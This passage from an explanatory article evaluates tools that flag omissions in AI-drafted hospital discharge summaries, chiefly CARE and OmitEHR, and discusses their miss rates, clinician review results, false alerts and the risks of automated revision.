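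The system also highlighted 71 of the 115 sentences in an average source, or 62%. With full notes from another set of hospital stays, it highlighted 236 of 359 sentences and still missed something in 94% of the drafts. Having to read two-thirds of the record would probably save a doctor little time over reading all of it.

Most of the highlighted sentences were probably false alarms. Two clinicians and GPT-5 each labelled 16 of the hospital-course drafts, and all three found about 16 or 17 omissions per draft. If that number is typical, only around 15 of the 71 highlighted sentences were real omissions.

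The guarantee also depends on who labelled the omissions in the calibration set. One clinician marked 264 source sentences as important and missing, the other marked 259, and they agreed on 222. This is fairly good agreement, and the system stayed within its limit by either clinician's labels, with average miss rates just under 10%. The clinicians agreed less on short consultation notes. With the same thresholds, the system missed 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, so it met its 15% limit by only one clinician's labels.

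Patients must also resemble those in the calibration set. Thresholds from the full-notes collection missed 15.5% of omissions on MIMIC-IV, which is only slightly over the limit, but a hospital would still need to recalibrate for a new specialty or summarising model.

In a small experiment, three of the study's own clinicians reviewed 75 summaries, some with highlights and some without. They marked 50.4% of the omissions without highlights and 60.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .08). The second figure rises to 79.0% if it includes every omission the software highlighted, whether or not the clinician paid attention to it. Reviews took no longer with highlights. According to an automatic check of the edited summaries, editing reduced omissions by about the same amount with and without highlights, so the experiment provides no evidence that highlights led to better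 summaries.

### Learning salience from past summaries

Using a language model to grade every sentence is expensive, and its ratings of importance may differ from a doctor's. *OmitEHR*, by Stanford researchers including some who worked on CARE, uses past hospital courses as evidence of what doctors consider important. SPEER had already learned from such evidence to guide drafting, but OmitEHR uses it to check finished drafts from any model.

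The researchers collected 5,000 internal medicine admissions of more than 24 hours. The notes, without the discharge summaries, contained 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per admission. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the hospital course a physician had written and gave it one of three labels:

- 0, not related: the hospital course makes no claim that the sentence supports (63.5% of sentences)
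- 1, indirectly related: the sentence adds a detail, such as a date or a value, to something in the hospital course (30.5%)
- 2, directly included: the hospital course states the same fact (5.9%)

For training, the researchers counted labels 1 and 2 as salient. Their model is small by current standards. It uses BioClinRoBERTa, an older language model trained on medical text, to turn each sentence into an embedding, and adds details such as the type of note, the sentence's position, the time until discharge and how often the sentence recurs. A further network compares the sentences within the admission, and the model then estimates the probability that each one is salient. Labelling all the admissions cost about $678, which a hospital would have to pay only once.

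To check a new draft, the software ranks the sentences in the notes by salience and keeps the top K. An LLM judge then applies the same three labels to the draft instead of a physician's text. The candidate omissions are

O = TopK(S) ∩ {s : coverage(s) = 0}

where S is the set of all sentences in the notes. In words, a candidate is a sentence that is both among the K most salient and unrelated to anything in the draft. Here is an example for Mr A, with invented probabilities and K = 4:

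| Sentence in the notes | Salience | Coverage by the draft | Candidate omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: pneumonia right lower lobe | 0.94 | 2 | No |
| Creatinine has doubled: acute kidney injury | 0.88 | 0 | Yes |
| Stop naproxen, hold ramipril | 0.75 | 2 | No |
| Pulse 140, new atrial fibrillation | 0.67 | 0 | Yes |
| Have sent sputum for TB culture | 0.31 | 0 | No, because it ranks fifth |

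The software finds the kidney injury and the atrial fibrillation but doesn't send the sentence about the TB culture to the judge. A larger K would include that sentence, along with more that don't matter.

The researchers used K = 100. Because the judge reads only these sentences and their surroundings, the cost hardly grows with the length of the record. A check took 17.7 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini as the judge, or 19.5 seconds and $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the same language models grade every sentence for importance as well cost about six times as much. These prices are low enough to check every draft, and the delay would not matter to a hospital that generates drafts overnight.

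### The blinded review of 25 drafts

To test whether the candidates were real omissions, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write hospital courses for 25 admissions. They ran both OmitEHR and a comparison pipeline, in which GPT-5-mini graded importance, on each draft. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each method, with access to the notes and the draft but without knowing which method had produced which list.

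| | OmitEHR | LLM-judge pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per draft confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per draft confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Drafts with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Top-ranked candidates confirmed by at least one clinician | 48% | 52% |
| Agreement between the clinicians (kappa) | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Both clinicians confirmed about four times as many of OmitEHR's candidates as of the other method's, which is good evidence that its list of ten is more useful. For a doctor who would read only one alert, the two methods were about equally good. The comparison used a small, cheap model to grade importance. A stronger model might narrow the gap, but the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in that role only to measure its cost.

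It is less clear that OmitEHR is better than a language model at ranking salient sentences above others. It scored slightly higher on the main test set (0.828 against 0.806, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but GPT-5-mini had labelled that test set, and OmitEHR had trained on labels from the same source. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, the language model scored higher (0.857 against 0.820), though the difference could be due to chance. When only directly included facts counted as salient, a retrained OmitEHR did better than the language model on the clinicians' labels by one of two measures. The blinded review is therefore stronger evidence for OmitEHR than these ranking scores.

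The number of omissions per draft may be too high, for two reasons. First, the software removed only identical sentences before ranking. Doctors often copy a line and change a few words, so two confirmed sentences may describe the same missing fact. Second, the reviewers did not know the patients, so each candidate came with an explanation written by another model. The researchers told that model not to give a verdict, but they also told it to describe what the draft did not state, which could have nudged reviewers towards seeing an omission. Both methods' candidates came with these explanations, so they are more likely to have inflated the counts than to have favoured OmitEHR.

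The study had no control items, so it can't show how large this effect was. The researchers could have mixed in sentences that the draft already covered, or that were plainly unimportant, and counted how often the two clinicians confirmed them as omissions.

### Where clinicians disagree

The two clinicians disagreed on 70 of OmitEHR's 250 candidate omissions. One confirmed 117 and the other 95. Among the candidates reviewed, Gemini's drafts averaged nearly six omissions each if one clinician's confirmation is enough, and fewer than three if both must confirm.

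Some of this disagreement may come from how sentences were chosen for review. In the CARE study, clinicians labelled every sentence, including many that were obviously unimportant or obviously covered, and their kappa for omissions in hospital courses was 0.82. OmitEHR's reviewers saw only sentences that a detector had picked out, so they had fewer easy decisions.

Clinicians disagreed even about what a physician's hospital course already contained. Two of them independently labelled 300 sentences 0, 1 or 2 and reached a kappa of 0.647, although the task required only comparing two texts, not judging importance. Most disagreements were over whether a sentence was "not related" or "indirectly related", the distinction that determines whether it counts as salient in training. GPT-5-mini's agreement with the two clinicians was lower, at 0.454 and 0.414. A third person reviewed the 58 cases in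 which both clinicians had rejected GPT-5-mini's label and sided with the model in 26, so some of these sentences were hard for both people and the model to classify.

Clinicians who rejected one of OmitEHR's candidates usually said it was unimportant. They gave this reason for 146 of the 179 candidates that at least one clinician rejected, and for 66 they said the draft already covered the fact. Better filtering for importance would therefore remove more false alerts than better checks for coverage.

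### How many omissions the detectors miss

The blinded review measured precision, the share of alerts that were correct, but not recall, the share of all important omissions that the software found. To measure recall, clinicians would have had to read all of the roughly 580 sentences in each record and list everything important that the draft lacked. The review therefore leaves open whether a draft with three confirmed omissions had, for example, four or fifteen in total.

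On average, the top 100 sentences included 52% of those labelled salient. An average test admission had about 220 salient sentences, so no ranking could have fitted them all into the top 100. Many were also details or repetitions of something the hospital course mentioned only briefly. The stricter label, which covers only directly included facts, is more informative. In a version trained on that label alone, the top 100 contained 78.5% of those facts, so more than a fifth of the facts that physicians had written down would still never reach the coverage check.

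When K was raised to 400, the original model's share rose to 92%, but the judge would then have to check most of the record. Neither figure measures recall for omissions, because the omitted facts may be the hardest to rank.

### Learning what physicians leave out

Like SPEER, OmitEHR learns from physicians' omissions as well as their good decisions. If the physicians in its training data rarely mentioned pending results, most sentences about those results received the label 0, and OmitEHR learned to rank such sentences low. This is why the TB culture comes fifth in the invented example. A detector trained this way is best at finding facts that physicians normally include but a summarising model has left out, and weakest on facts that physicians also tend to omit.

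CARE has a similar weakness, because GPT-5 used the physician's summary as a guide to identify important sentences. The problem also affects consultation notes. Fox and colleagues had models audit 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy with the conversation. In one collection, missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies.

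A hospital could compensate by using fixed rules to check for facts physicians are known to forget. Laboratory systems already record which tests have no result, so ordinary software could compare that list with the draft without having to be trained to recognise whether pending tests are important. The same approach could work for medicines stopped during the stay. It would not catch an unusual fact that has no field in the record, such as a consultant's advice to watch for a rare complication.

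### The burden of false alerts

An alert is useful only if doctors read it. Both clinicians rejected 109 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates. At that rate, a doctor who received ten alerts per draft would see about four that weren't worth adding. That may be tolerable if a glance is enough to dismiss an alert, and ten alerts would take much less work to check than CARE's 71 highlighted sentences. Clinicians in the CARE experiment took about eight seconds per source sentence, including the time to read and edit the summary. At that pace, 71 sentences would take more than nine minutes, three times as long as the New York residents were given to edit a whole text.

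A shorter list would not necessarily be more accurate. At least one clinician confirmed 64% of OmitEHR's top five candidates and 56% of its top ten, but 48% of those ranked first. With 25 drafts, these differences could be due to chance, though they suggest that the ranking doesn't reliably put the best candidate first. To choose a list length, a hospital would have to weigh missed omissions against time wasted on incorrect candidates, and the study does not measure missed omissions.

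Ranking facts by the harm their omission could cause would be better than ranking them by how likely a physician is to mention them. A pending cancer test belongs above the date of a chest X-ray, even if physicians mention X-rays more often. CARE could give more weight to severe omissions, its developers note, but they had no clinically validated weights to use.

### Giving the omissions back to the model

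Software could send the candidates to the summarising model and ask for a revised draft, which would spare the doctor the alerts. *OmitEHR* proposes this but does not test it, so there is no direct evidence that it improves drafts.

In the SPEER experiments, a plain list of concepts helped Mistral cover more of the right facts but also led it to add more unsupported ones. Revision could have the same effect. It would also add unimportant candidates that a doctor would have dismissed, and if these make up four of every ten additions, the draft grows longer and the important facts are harder to find.

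Revising a draft to fix omissions could also introduce errors. A detector that ranks sentences from the notes doesn't check whether later notes have superseded them. If a draft correctly leaves out an outdated line such as "continue heparin", the detector might flag it as missing, and the summarising model might then write that the patient is still on heparin. The revised draft would need another check for faithfulness, preferably against the most recent notes.

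The detector also can't be used to judge whether the revision worked. Once the model has added the candidates, the detector will mark them as covered, whether or not they were worth adding. In a fair test, clinicians would compare the original and revised drafts without knowing which was which. They would need to check each draft against the full notes, not the detector's list, and count its important omissions, false statements and words.
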